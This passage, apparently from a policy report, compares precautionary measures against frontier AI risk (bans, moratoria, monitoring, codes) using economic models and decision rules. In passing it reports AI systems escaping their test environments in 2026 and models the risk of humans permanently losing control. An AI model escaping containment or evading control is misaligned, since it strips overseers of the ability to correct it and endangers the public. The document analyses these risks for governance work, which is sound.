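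None of these percentages measures the size of an effect. If 90% of experts agree that audits would reduce a risk, each of them might expect a reduction of 1% or of 50%. The effects of different measures also can't simply be added. If an audit and a company's own assessment would each catch half of all dangerous models, together they would catch three-quarters if their errors were independent, but only half if both relied on the same tests. Nor does an expert's approval of a measure mean that they accept its drawbacks, which economists have tried to model.

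### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that makes everyone richer each year but might also kill everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. The best choice gives the highest value of:

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*e^(*gT*))

The first part is the chance of surviving for *T* years when the yearly chance of extinction is δ. The second is how much people value their consumption, which starts at *c* and grows at rate *g*. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth *g*/δ times a year's consumption.

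With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that it is worth about six times as much today. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable (economists call this log utility), it takes 40 years to get from six to ten. By then people consume about 55 times as much, but there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies before that point. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's institute for economic policy (SIEPR), adds that if the risk doubles, people with these preferences should never switch the AI on. This is because *g*/δ, growth divided by risk, falls to five, and a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

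The answer depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses its value. Jones also tries higher risk aversion, at which even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than today. With the original 1% risk, people would then run the AI for about four and a half years and accept a total extinction risk of about 4%. Nobody knows which preferences are right for a whole society, and Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may be unusually tolerant of risk and take gambles that the average person would refuse.

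These estimates also depend on the discount rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if a planner discounts future welfare, quick gains from growth can outweigh later extinction, even when extinction is certain. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the end of humanity a century from now would count about a twentieth as much as it would today. A government that finds this unacceptable should use a much lower rate for extinction than for ordinary investments.

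Jones's basic model is more relevant to a permanent ban than to a moratorium because, in it, the yearly risk stays the same however long society waits. A delay in the model therefore postpones both the growth and the danger but can't make AI safer.

### Waiting while society learns

Delay has a purpose if people learn something in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast different sectors of the economy should adopt a productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. Some sectors could not go back to the old technology after the harm appeared. In a simplified form of the condition that Acemoglu and Lensman derive, a sector should adopt the technology now if:

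extra output this year ≥ *p* × *D* / (*r* − *g*)

Here *p* is the chance each year of getting stuck with a harmful technology, *D* is the yearly loss if that happens, *r* is the discount rate, and *g* is the rate at which the technology and its damage grow. Suppose adoption would add $2 billion to output this year, *p* is 2%, *D* is $3 billion and *r* is 5%. The expected loss is $1.5 billion if *g* is 1%, so the sector should adopt the technology, but it rises to $3 billion if *g* is 3%, in which case the sector should wait.

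*Regulating Transformative Technologies* shows that, surprisingly, faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when its damage is large and proportional to its productivity. The result depends on that proportionality, which is plausible for misuse, since a more capable model can help with a worse weapon. It is less plausible for a harm such as bias in a hiring tool, which need not get worse as the model improves.

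Gradual adoption then makes sense because people can learn whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it is, and that a dangerous technology would have a 10% chance of causing harm each year. After ten years without harm, they should lower their estimate to about 26%. If the other figures stayed the same, the expected loss in the fast-growing case would fall from $3 billion to about $1.6 billion, and the sector could adopt the technology. Without regulation, companies would adopt it too early because they don't bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

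The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may learn about harms only by using AI. In that case, a decade without apparent harm would teach them nothing if hardly anyone had used it, and faster adoption would reveal problems sooner. The argument is stronger when people can reverse adoption. For a chatbot in a tax office, which officials can withdraw, it favours monitoring over a halt. It does not work for a system that might escape human control, because people might not get the chance to use what they learned.

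### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when:

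(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The higher figure is a poor guide to acceptable risk because it comes from an average in which a 3% chance of a very long life outweighs a 97% chance that everyone dies soon. Bostrom presents it as a first step and later gives extra years less value as a life gets longer.

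The calculations about timing are more relevant to a moratorium. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, but 2% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch (80% of the 2.5%). The gain and loss almost cancel, and the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five points, while little more than 1% of people die who would have survived the launch, so the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

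Few governments would approve a launch at that level of risk. It is optimal in the model because the calculation includes only people who are already alive. Bostrom states this restriction openly and does not defend it as the whole of ethics. If a government instead cared only about humanity's survival, and all other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it would wait much longer. With an initial AI risk of 20%, again falling by a tenth each year, it would launch after about 29 years, when the risk was below 1%. Whether to wait eight months or 29 years therefore depends on whether future generations count.

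Bostrom also suggests that a pause may do the most good once researchers have the dangerous system in front of them, because safety research may go fastest then. In one scenario, risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore often favours developing the system quickly and pausing before its full release, but warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The developer would have to keep the system contained while people study it, but two of OpenAI's experimental systems got out of their test environments in August and September 2026.

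### Using a halt for safety research

A halt reduces risk only to the extent that someone uses the time it provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a laboratory that divides its chips among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The modelled period runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control.

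Under one policy, the laboratory spends the first year using all its chips for safety research and then develops stronger models at the original pace. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get nothing from the laboratory's chips until development ends, and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

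These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To stay under Gan's limit of about 5% risk a month, researchers must make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving its danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months in the main scenario, even with every chip used for safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay before a rival would catch up. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

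The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as illustrations of that group's judgements. Surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of only 5% to 10%. A pause that moves research chips into safety work builds up knowledge about four times as fast as one that gives all the chips to customers, and this finding depends less on the 75% estimate. A treaty that stops training without specifying how the chips should be used instead could therefore lose most of its value.

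### Searching for policies by simulation

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried to compare far more policies than a panel of experts could. They chose political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism as three harms that AI might cause through the media. Members of the public had suggested remedies for these harms, and the 31 for political manipulation alone can be combined into more than two billion packages.

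For each package it tested, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the remedies were in force. A model then scored how severe and widespread the harm still seemed. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that combines parts of the best packages and repeats the process, to find packages with a high score:

score = α × harm reduced − β × cost + γ × public support

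The weights α, β and γ reflect the user's priorities. When all three were equal, the best package usually contained one or two remedies and lowered severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm counted, the best package contained 11 remedies on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points, less than half a point more. When the researchers ignored cost, two-thirds of the runs included at least one remedy that their experts considered legally or technically unworkable.

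The simulation measures how harmful a story seems to readers, which may differ from how much harm a policy would prevent. The model's severity scores followed people's average ratings fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), but individual raters hardly agreed with one another in the data used to develop the scoring. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves, on a three-point scale. They call the work a proof of concept and want people to review any suggestions it produces.

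The difficulty is greater for frontier AI, because a language model could write a convincing story in which a moratorium succeeds and another in which it fails, and there is no record of past moratoria on superintelligence to check them against. The method is more useful for showing how much a recommendation depends on its weights. A government that ranks measures by a formula should publish its weights and show how the results change when the weights do.

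### The evidence for each measure

Evidence from other industries can fill some of the gaps. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patents are a rough measure of innovation, and AI companies may react differently from implant makers. But the finding suggests that uncertainty about legal duties can itself reduce innovation, which is a reason to write a binding code clearly.

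The table below applies the six criteria to the version of each measure that passed the earlier tests, for the threat of a sudden catastrophe. "Measured" means someone has observed the result, "opinion" means the entry rests on expert judgement, including models built on such judgement, and "guess" means no study supports a figure. Most of the measured entries concern obedience and timing. Every entry for risk removed is an opinion or a guess, so a government should use ranges there. For example, a code that would remove 20% to 50% of a risk if obeyed, and has a 50% to 90% chance of being obeyed, would lower the risk by 10% to 45%.

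| Criterion | Ban on training superintelligence | Verified international moratorium | Compulsory monitoring with triggers | Code with legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if obeyed | Most of the risk from superintelligence, little from existing models (guess) | From 75% to 8% in Gan's scenario (opinion) | 70–91% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought incident reports would help; size unknown (opinion) | Almost half, if it works as well as "pragmatic mitigations" (opinion) |
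| Chance of obedience | Doubtful for secret state projects: the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons (measured in another field) | Uncertain: the nuclear test halt, which had no inspectors, lasted almost three years (measured in another field) | Incomplete: companies found or disclosed several incidents months late (measured) | Companies showed that they had met about half of their voluntary promises of 2023 (measured); more with legal force (guess) |
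| Benefits lost or delayed | Whatever superintelligence would add, until repeal (guess) | 4–13% of the value of five years of AI services, from Gan's illustrative figures (guess) | Staff time and some commercial secrecy (guess) | Slower releases, and less innovation if duties are unclear (guess) |
| New risks | Development moves abroad or into secret (guess) | A sudden jump in ability when the halt ends (guess) | Leaks of dangerous information (guess) | False reassurance (guess) |
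| Reversibility | Needs a new law, and researchers who left may not return (guess) | Good with a clear end condition: the American pause on virus research ended after three years (measured in another field) | Easy to stop, though leaked secrets stay public (guess) | Easy, since drafters can revise it without a vote in parliament (guess) |
| Time to take effect | Months for a national law once it passes, years for a treaty (guess) | Almost five years from talks to treaty for nuclear tests (measured in another field) | About a year from signature to the start date of New York's law (measured) | Ten months to draft the European code and about another year until enforcement (measured) |

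## Ranking the measures under uncertainty

The six criteria describe what each measure would do, but they don't rank the measures. To rank them, a government needs a decision rule, a method for turning estimates into a choice. Several rules are in common use, and they can lead to different choices from the same estimates, so a government should be able to defend its rule as well as its estimates.

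### An invented example

Suppose a government does not know whether the danger from frontier AI is low, moderate or severe. For each case, it estimates the loss under each measure, from 0 (no loss) to 100 (the worst outcome it considers possible). The loss includes harm from AI and harm from the measure itself, such as delayed medicines. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Loss if the danger is low | Loss if it is moderate | Loss if it is severe |
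|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | 2 | 50 | 95 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 20 | 85 |
| Moratorium | 25 | 28 | 45 |
| Ban | 42 | 42 | 40 |

The code imposes almost no burden but gives little protection against a severe danger. The ban imposes about the same burden in every case, because people give up the benefits of the forbidden systems whether or not those systems would have been dangerous.

The government can begin by looking for dominance. One measure dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. For example, suppose one country halted alone and the losses were 27, 40 and 88. The international moratorium would dominate this option, so the government could drop the lone halt without knowing any probabilities. None of the four measures in the table dominates another. The code is best if the danger is low, monitoring if it is moderate, and the ban if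 it is severe.

If the government is willing to assign probabilities, it can calculate each measure's expected loss by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the chances of a low, moderate and severe danger are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

- Code: 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 95 = 20.9
- Monitoring: 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 85 = 16.7
- Moratorium: 0.7 × 25 + 0.2 × 28 + 0.1 × 45 = 27.6
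- Ban: 0.7 × 42 + 0.2 × 42 + 0.1 × 40 = 41.8

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss, so it wins under this rule.

A government that distrusts the probabilities could instead choose the measure whose worst case is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. The highest losses are 95 for the code, 85 for monitoring, 45 for the moratorium and 42 for the ban, so it would choose the ban.

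A third rule is to choose the measure with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the loss a government suffers and the smallest loss it could have had in the same case. If the danger turns out to be low, the moratorium leads to a loss of 25 and the code to the smallest loss, 2, so a government that chose the moratorium has a regret of 25 − 2 = 23.

| Measure | Regret if low | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Maximum regret |
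|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | 0 | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| Monitoring | 4 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Moratorium | 23 | 8 | 5 | 23 |
| Ban | 40 | 22 | 0 | 40 |

The moratorium ranks first this time because it is never very far from the best measure, although it isn't the best in any of the three cases.

The regret rule suits a decision in which either choice could be a serious mistake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the possible errors for a state considering a treaty against work towards superintelligence. Refusing to sign could end in human extinction. Signing could deprive the state of the economic, military and medical benefits of frontier AI, and leave it behind any country that stayed out or cheated. The worst-case rule counts forgone benefits only when they make the worst case worse, whereas the regret rule counts them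 in every case.

People who favour precaution disagree about which of these two rules expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, and it might save the lake, fail, or be unnecessary. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, the worst result of treating the lake is a loss of 17, and the worst result of leaving it alone is a loss of 12. Doing nothing is therefore the better choice under the worst-case rule, but treatment is better under the regret rule because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

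If a secret project breaks a ban and causes a catastrophe, society suffers both the catastrophe and the losses from the ban. In the invented example, the ban has the least bad worst case only because the government assumed that people would obey it. If the government treated a breach as a real possibility, the ban could have the worst outcome of all four measures.

### How much the probabilities matter

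The government can ask how likely a severe danger would have to be before it changed its mind. Suppose the chance of a moderate danger stays at 0.2 and the chance of a severe one is *s*, which leaves 0.8 − *s* for a low danger. The expected losses are:

Monitoring: 6(0.8 − *s*) + 20 × 0.2 + 85*s* = 8.8 + 79*s*

Moratorium: 25(0.8 − *s*) + 28 × 0.2 + 45*s* = 25.6 + 20*s*

Monitoring and the moratorium are equal when 59*s* = 16.8, so the moratorium ranks above monitoring once the chance of a severe danger passes about 0.28. The ban ranks above the moratorium only when that chance passes about 0.75.

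This kind of calculation is useful when nobody can name an exact probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes pure uncertainty, where people cannot assign any probabilities, from bounded uncertainty, where they know only that a probability lies within some range. If the government is confident that the chance of a severe danger is between 5% and 20%, monitoring has the lowest expected loss throughout that range, so settling on an exact figure would not change the choice. The exact figure does matter if the range is 5% to 40%, because the measure with the lowest expected loss then depends on where in the range the probability lies.

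Some people respond to pure uncertainty by treating every case as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the example shows why. With a one-third chance for each case, the expected loss is 32.7 for the moratorium and 37 for monitoring, so the moratorium ranks first. But suppose an official divides "low danger" into "no danger" and "slight danger", with the same losses in both. With four equally likely cases, the expected loss is 30.75 for the moratorium and 29.25 for monitoring, so the ranking reverses even though the official has learned nothing new about AI.

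The scale of the losses can matter as much as the probabilities. If a severe danger means human extinction, many people would consider it far more than twice as bad as a moderate danger, and a scale that stops at 100 obscures this. If the government multiplied all the losses in the severe case by ten and kept the original probabilities, the expected loss would be 68.1 for the moratorium, 77.8 for the ban, 93.2 for monitoring and 106.4 for the code. The moratorium would then have the lowest expected loss even with only a 10% chance of a severe danger.

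### When to plan for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions for using the worst-case rule in 2006, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's illustration, in which option A brings either $100 or a gunshot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should choose B, because another $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for reasoning in this way:

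1. People cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Frontier AI meets the realism condition fairly well, given the experts' estimates and the escapes of 2026. An escape still falls far short of a catastrophe, so extinction is more open to doubt than a serious cyberattack.

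The possible outcomes are also unacceptable, since they include millions of deaths. But the worst-case rule is useful only if the measure it selects guarantees something better. If one secret project could cause extinction under a ban, a moratorium or a code of practice, all three have the same worst case and the rule cannot rank them. Any worst-case argument for a ban or a moratorium therefore depends on verification, because without it neither measure guarantees a better outcome.

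It is less clear whether people lack reliable probabilities. Estimates of catastrophe from AI by 2030 range from well below 1% to more than 20%, partly because they cover different catastrophes. Sunstein wonders whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. But he also thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and officials can usually set some bounds. A government that can do so would discard information by considering only the worst case.

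The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. One reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone who sees extinction this way will give little weight to a new medicine, but a patient who needs it may disagree, so whether the condition is met depends on people's values as well as the evidence. The condition is easier to meet for a short halt than for a permanent ban, because a halt would only delay most of the gains.

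Frontier AI thus only partly meets Gardiner's conditions. Sunstein suggests that in such cases, even without probabilities, it can help to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what people would lose by avoiding it. In the invented example, choosing the moratorium over monitoring improves the worst case by 40 points but loses 19 points if the danger is low. Moving from the moratorium to the ban improves the worst case by only 3 more points and loses another 17 if the danger is low. A cautious government could reasonably choose the moratorium over monitoring but decline to go as far as the ban.

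*There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a more general doubt about whether any single rule captures precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. A ship's captain might slow down, post a lookout and stay further from the rocks without calculating which worst case is least bad. This is a fair warning against relying on one formula, but a government with limited money and political support still has to choose among precautions.

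### The case for expected value

Critics of worst-case reasoning argue that decision-makers should use probabilities even when they are rough. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik gives the example of two new pesticides, each studied only once. The results suggest that pesticide A probably causes cancer, while B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumed the worst about everything unproven would spend as much effort controlling B as A. Tomasik thinks the regulator should instead estimate the chance of harm, at 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, rather than treat harm from both as certain. Likewise, an AI regulator with few inspectors should send more of them to a model that keeps escaping its test environment than to one that never has.

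This objection applies to a crude form of precaution, and Tomasik still favours going slowly on expected-value grounds. If a transformative technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a delay loses comparatively little, whereas a disaster could be permanent. Tomasik adds that careful developers cannot wait too long if careless ones are catching up, and would prefer all sides to agree on controls, as in an arms treaty.

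An expected value is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly. An expected loss of 16.7 looks like a measurement even when the probabilities used to calculate it are guesses, so a government that publishes one should also publish the range of probabilities over which its choice would stay the same.

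There is also a middle way. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, while still counting the good ones. One version squares the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For monitoring, the chance of a loss no greater than 6 is 0.7, which becomes 0.49, and the chance of a loss no greater than 20 is 0.9, which becomes 0.81. The best outcome then has a weight of 0.49, the middle one 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32, and the worst one 0.19:

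0.49 × 6 + 0.32 × 20 + 0.19 × 85 = 25.5

The moratorium scores 29.8 with the same weights. Monitoring still ranks first, but its lead has fallen from 10.9 points to 4.3. With this attitude to risk, the moratorium overtakes monitoring once the chance of a severe danger passes about 14%, half the earlier threshold.

Buchak accepts that individuals may reasonably be bold or cautious with their own lives, but thinks that someone choosing for others without knowing their attitude to risk should presume the greatest caution a reasonable person could have. Buchak applies this to climate policy, which affects people not yet born, but it also fits frontier AI, since most people at risk have no say in what the laboratories do. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) adds that concern about bad outcomes is a better basis for precaution than discomfort with unknown probabilities.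 On that view, a government may be cautious about AI even if forecasters eventually agree on the odds.

### Does precaution contradict itself?

The philosopher Martin Peterson objects that a precautionary ranking conflicts with the basic requirements of rational choice. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves two theorems to this effect. The more powerful one shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

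- Precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, choose the safer one, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- Trade-offs: if an option becomes more likely to bring a mediocre result instead of a good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
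- Order: the decision-maker can compare any two options, and the preferences do not go round in a circle.
- Dominance: the decision-maker never prefers an option to one that is at least as good in every case.

The conflict is mainly between the precaution condition and the trade-off condition. Suppose a moratorium makes a catastrophe less likely than monitoring does, but also makes it more likely that a cure will arrive late. Under the trade-off condition, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly offsets the higher chance of a late cure, so the government is indifferent between the two measures. But if that reduction is large enough for precaution to apply, the government must prefer the moratorium, which contradicts its indifference.

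Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's theorem but rejects its premises. Peterson's framework requires a list of all possible outcomes, but many people think precaution matters most when nobody can write such a list. This objection limits where the theorem applies but does not refute it. It has some force for frontier AI, since a new model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for.

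Boyer-Kassem objects mainly to the trade-off condition. Precaution rests on the idea that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to compensate for. Anyone who believes this has already rejected the trade-off condition, so the conflict between precaution and that condition is unsurprising.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's version of precaution is poor because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In an example with Boyer-Kassem's structure but invented percentages, engineers can repair a leak at a nuclear plant in two ways. One method has a 10% chance of killing the repair team in a single kind of accident. The other could kill them in any of five kinds of accident, each with a 5% chance, for a total of 25%. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 5% is lower than 10%, even though that method is much more dangerous overall. An AI regulator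 would make the same mistake by comparing models only on their most likely route to disaster.

In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintained that each objection could be answered. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied that supporters of precaution are inconsistent only with a condition they never accepted. On this reading, the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and choosing between them is a question of values.

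That reply is convincing, but it commits supporters of precaution to more than they may realise. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a similar result with much weaker assumptions, which allow for unknown probabilities and for values that people cannot compare. Conflict arises if it is acceptable to choose the noticeably more dangerous option in even one pair. To avoid this, a government would have to hold that no benefit could justify a noticeable increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Very few governments behave like that. Many allow nuclear power stations or research on dangerous viruses, for example.

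Stewart discusses a two-step rule that uses both kinds of reasoning. The government first keeps every measure that has the lowest expected loss under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. It then picks the one with the smallest expected loss under the probabilities least favourable to it. Suppose the chance of a severe danger in the invented example could be anything from 5% to 40%, with the chance of a moderate danger still at 20%. The first step eliminates the code and the ban because each has a higher expected loss than another measure throughout the range. At 40%, the expected loss is 40.4 for monitoring and 33.6 for the moratorium, so the government picks the moratorium. If the range were only 5% to 20%, only monitoring would pass the first step.

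This rule seems well suited to frontier AI, because it uses what people know about the probabilities and adds caution only where they disagree. Its weakness is that the result can depend on the highest probability anyone considers reasonable. In the example, a government that raises the top of the range from 25% to 30% switches from monitoring to the moratorium. Campaigners would therefore have a strong incentive to argue about which experts count as reasonable.

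### Scoring several criteria

A government that does not want to express every effect as a loss on one scale can use weighted scoring. It scores each measure on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, and adds the results. The table gives invented scores out of 10.

| Measure | Safety gained | Benefits kept | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | 3 | 9 | 9 |
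| Monitoring | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Moratorium | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Ban | 9 | 2 | 2 |

If safety has a weight of 40% and the other two criteria 30% each, monitoring scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1 and the moratorium scores 6.5. If the government changes the weight on safety and splits the rest equally, the code ranks first when safety has a weight below 20%, monitoring between 20% and 50%, the moratorium between 50% and about 78%, and the ban above that.

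Adding scores also works badly when one criterion multiplies another. A measure's expected reduction in risk is the risk it would remove if followed, multiplied by the chance of compliance. A ban that scores 9 out of 10 for risk removed and 1 for compliance averages 5, but its expected reduction in risk is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A government should therefore combine effectiveness and compliance into one estimate before adding scores for other criteria.

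Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores the text of AI policies on how strongly it emphasises each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition between companies, and industrial policy. They combined expert opinion with computer analysis of policy documents to write a scoring guide for each aim. They publish the guides and the weights so users can judge whether they agree with the priorities behind them.

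The tool could help a legislator with hundreds of bills to read find the ones that deal mainly with export controls or consumer protection. It is also more consistent than a commercial chatbot, whose answers, as Carvão and colleagues point out, vary with the model and the wording of the question. They accept that no policy analysis can be free of values, and they make theirs easy to challenge.

However, the tool cannot rank the four measures by how much good they would do. Carvão and colleagues state that it assesses relevance and alignment, not effectiveness or desirability. A voluntary code that repeatedly mentioned safety might score as highly on safety as a treaty with inspectors. The five aims also omit three of the six criteria for comparing precautionary measures: how likely a measure is to be obeyed, how long it takes to work and how easily it can be undone. A government could use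 the tool to sort proposals before comparing them, but it would still need separate estimates of their effects.

### Measures that work in several futures

Another approach is to look for a measure that does acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than the best one for the most likely future. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has set out scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and thinks the evidence cannot yet rule any of them out.

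*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. They then look for changes that would prevent the failure. People can take part without agreeing on which future is most likely.

In the invented example, a government might count any loss above 50 as a failure. The code and monitoring then fail if the danger is severe, while the moratorium and the ban never fail. The government would next test its assumptions, for instance by adding a future in which a major state secretly breaks the moratorium. If the loss in that future were 90, the moratorium would fail too, and the government would know to focus on verification. One drawback is that the result depends on the limit the government chooses. With a limit of 43, only the ban would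 pass.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has used scenarios to choose AI policies for Europe. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes five futures. In "Plateau", progress slows. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate, and in "Arms Race", the United States and China compete for military and economic advantage. In "Diplomacy", a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate. In "Takeoff", AI systems fully automate their own research.

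CFG began with more than forty policies. Evaluators judged each one's urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the five futures, stated how confident they were in recommending it, and each picked a top ten. CFG kept twenty policies and flagged any for which at least three evaluators saw significant risks in a particular future. The twenty include promoting the European Union's code of practice as a global safety baseline and developing verification tools that Europe could offer to rival powers.

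The list includes neither a ban nor a moratorium, but this is weak evidence against them, because CFG favoured politically achievable policies and left out those that suited only certain futures. A moratorium could be politically impossible in "Arms Race" and still be the best response in "Diplomacy", where CFG expects governments to discuss pauses in development. CFG's scores are also the evaluators' judgements rather than model results, so different evaluators might have kept different policies.

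The five futures are still a useful test for the four measures. In "Plateau", a code might be enough, and a narrow ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little because nobody could build it. In "Big AI", a regulator would have only a few companies to monitor, but those companies would be powerful enough to resist. A moratorium would be hardest to agree on in "Arms Race". In "Takeoff", a code that takes months to revise would soon be out of date, and monitoring would help only if someone could order a halt within days. Compulsory monitoring has some value in all five futures, since even a moratorium needs it, but in "Takeoff" it would probably not be enough by itself.

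CFG also warns against picking single items from its list, because some policies depend on others. A ranking that treats measures as alternatives can miss this. For example, verification tools might score poorly on their own because they don't restrain anyone, but a moratorium could be useless without them.

### Signs of a bad ranking

The most common fault is to hide the weights. An official might report that monitoring scored 7.1 and the moratorium 6.5 without mentioning that safety counted for only 40%. Using a simple average does not avoid the problem, because it gives every criterion the same weight. Readers can check how far the weights would have to change for another measure to rank first. If a few percentage points would be enough, the ranking is close to a tie.

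Double counting is harder to notice. A list of criteria might include economic growth, innovation and competitiveness, which overlap heavily, but only one entry for safety. With equal weights, economic effects would make up three-quarters of the score. Supporters of a ban could similarly give safety extra weight by listing misuse, cyberattacks and national security separately. Merging criteria that measure the same thing before assigning weights avoids this problem.

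Many arguments about AI policy compare an ideal version of one measure with a realistic version of another. A campaigner may assume that every country would obey a ban, while pointing out that companies break voluntary codes. Suppose there were an even chance that someone would break the ban in the invented example, with a loss of 95 if the danger was severe. The ban's expected loss under severe danger would then be 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 95 = 67.5 instead of 40. Opponents of a ban make the reverse mistake when they compare a ban that everyone evades with a code that a well-staffed regulator enforces. Comparisons should use the same assumptions about cheating, funding and political support for every measure, unless there is evidence that the measures differ in these respects.

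A ranking can also leave out an option, such as inaction. The regret rule is particularly sensitive to omissions because it compares each measure with the best one available. Adding or removing an option can therefore change the order of the others.

Finally, someone may choose the rule after seeing the results. In the invented example, a supporter of monitoring could cite expected loss, a supporter of the moratorium could cite regret, and a supporter of the ban could cite the worst case, using the same table. A government can guard against this by publishing its rule, criteria and weights before anyone fills in the numbers.

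## Choosing and ordering measures when people disagree

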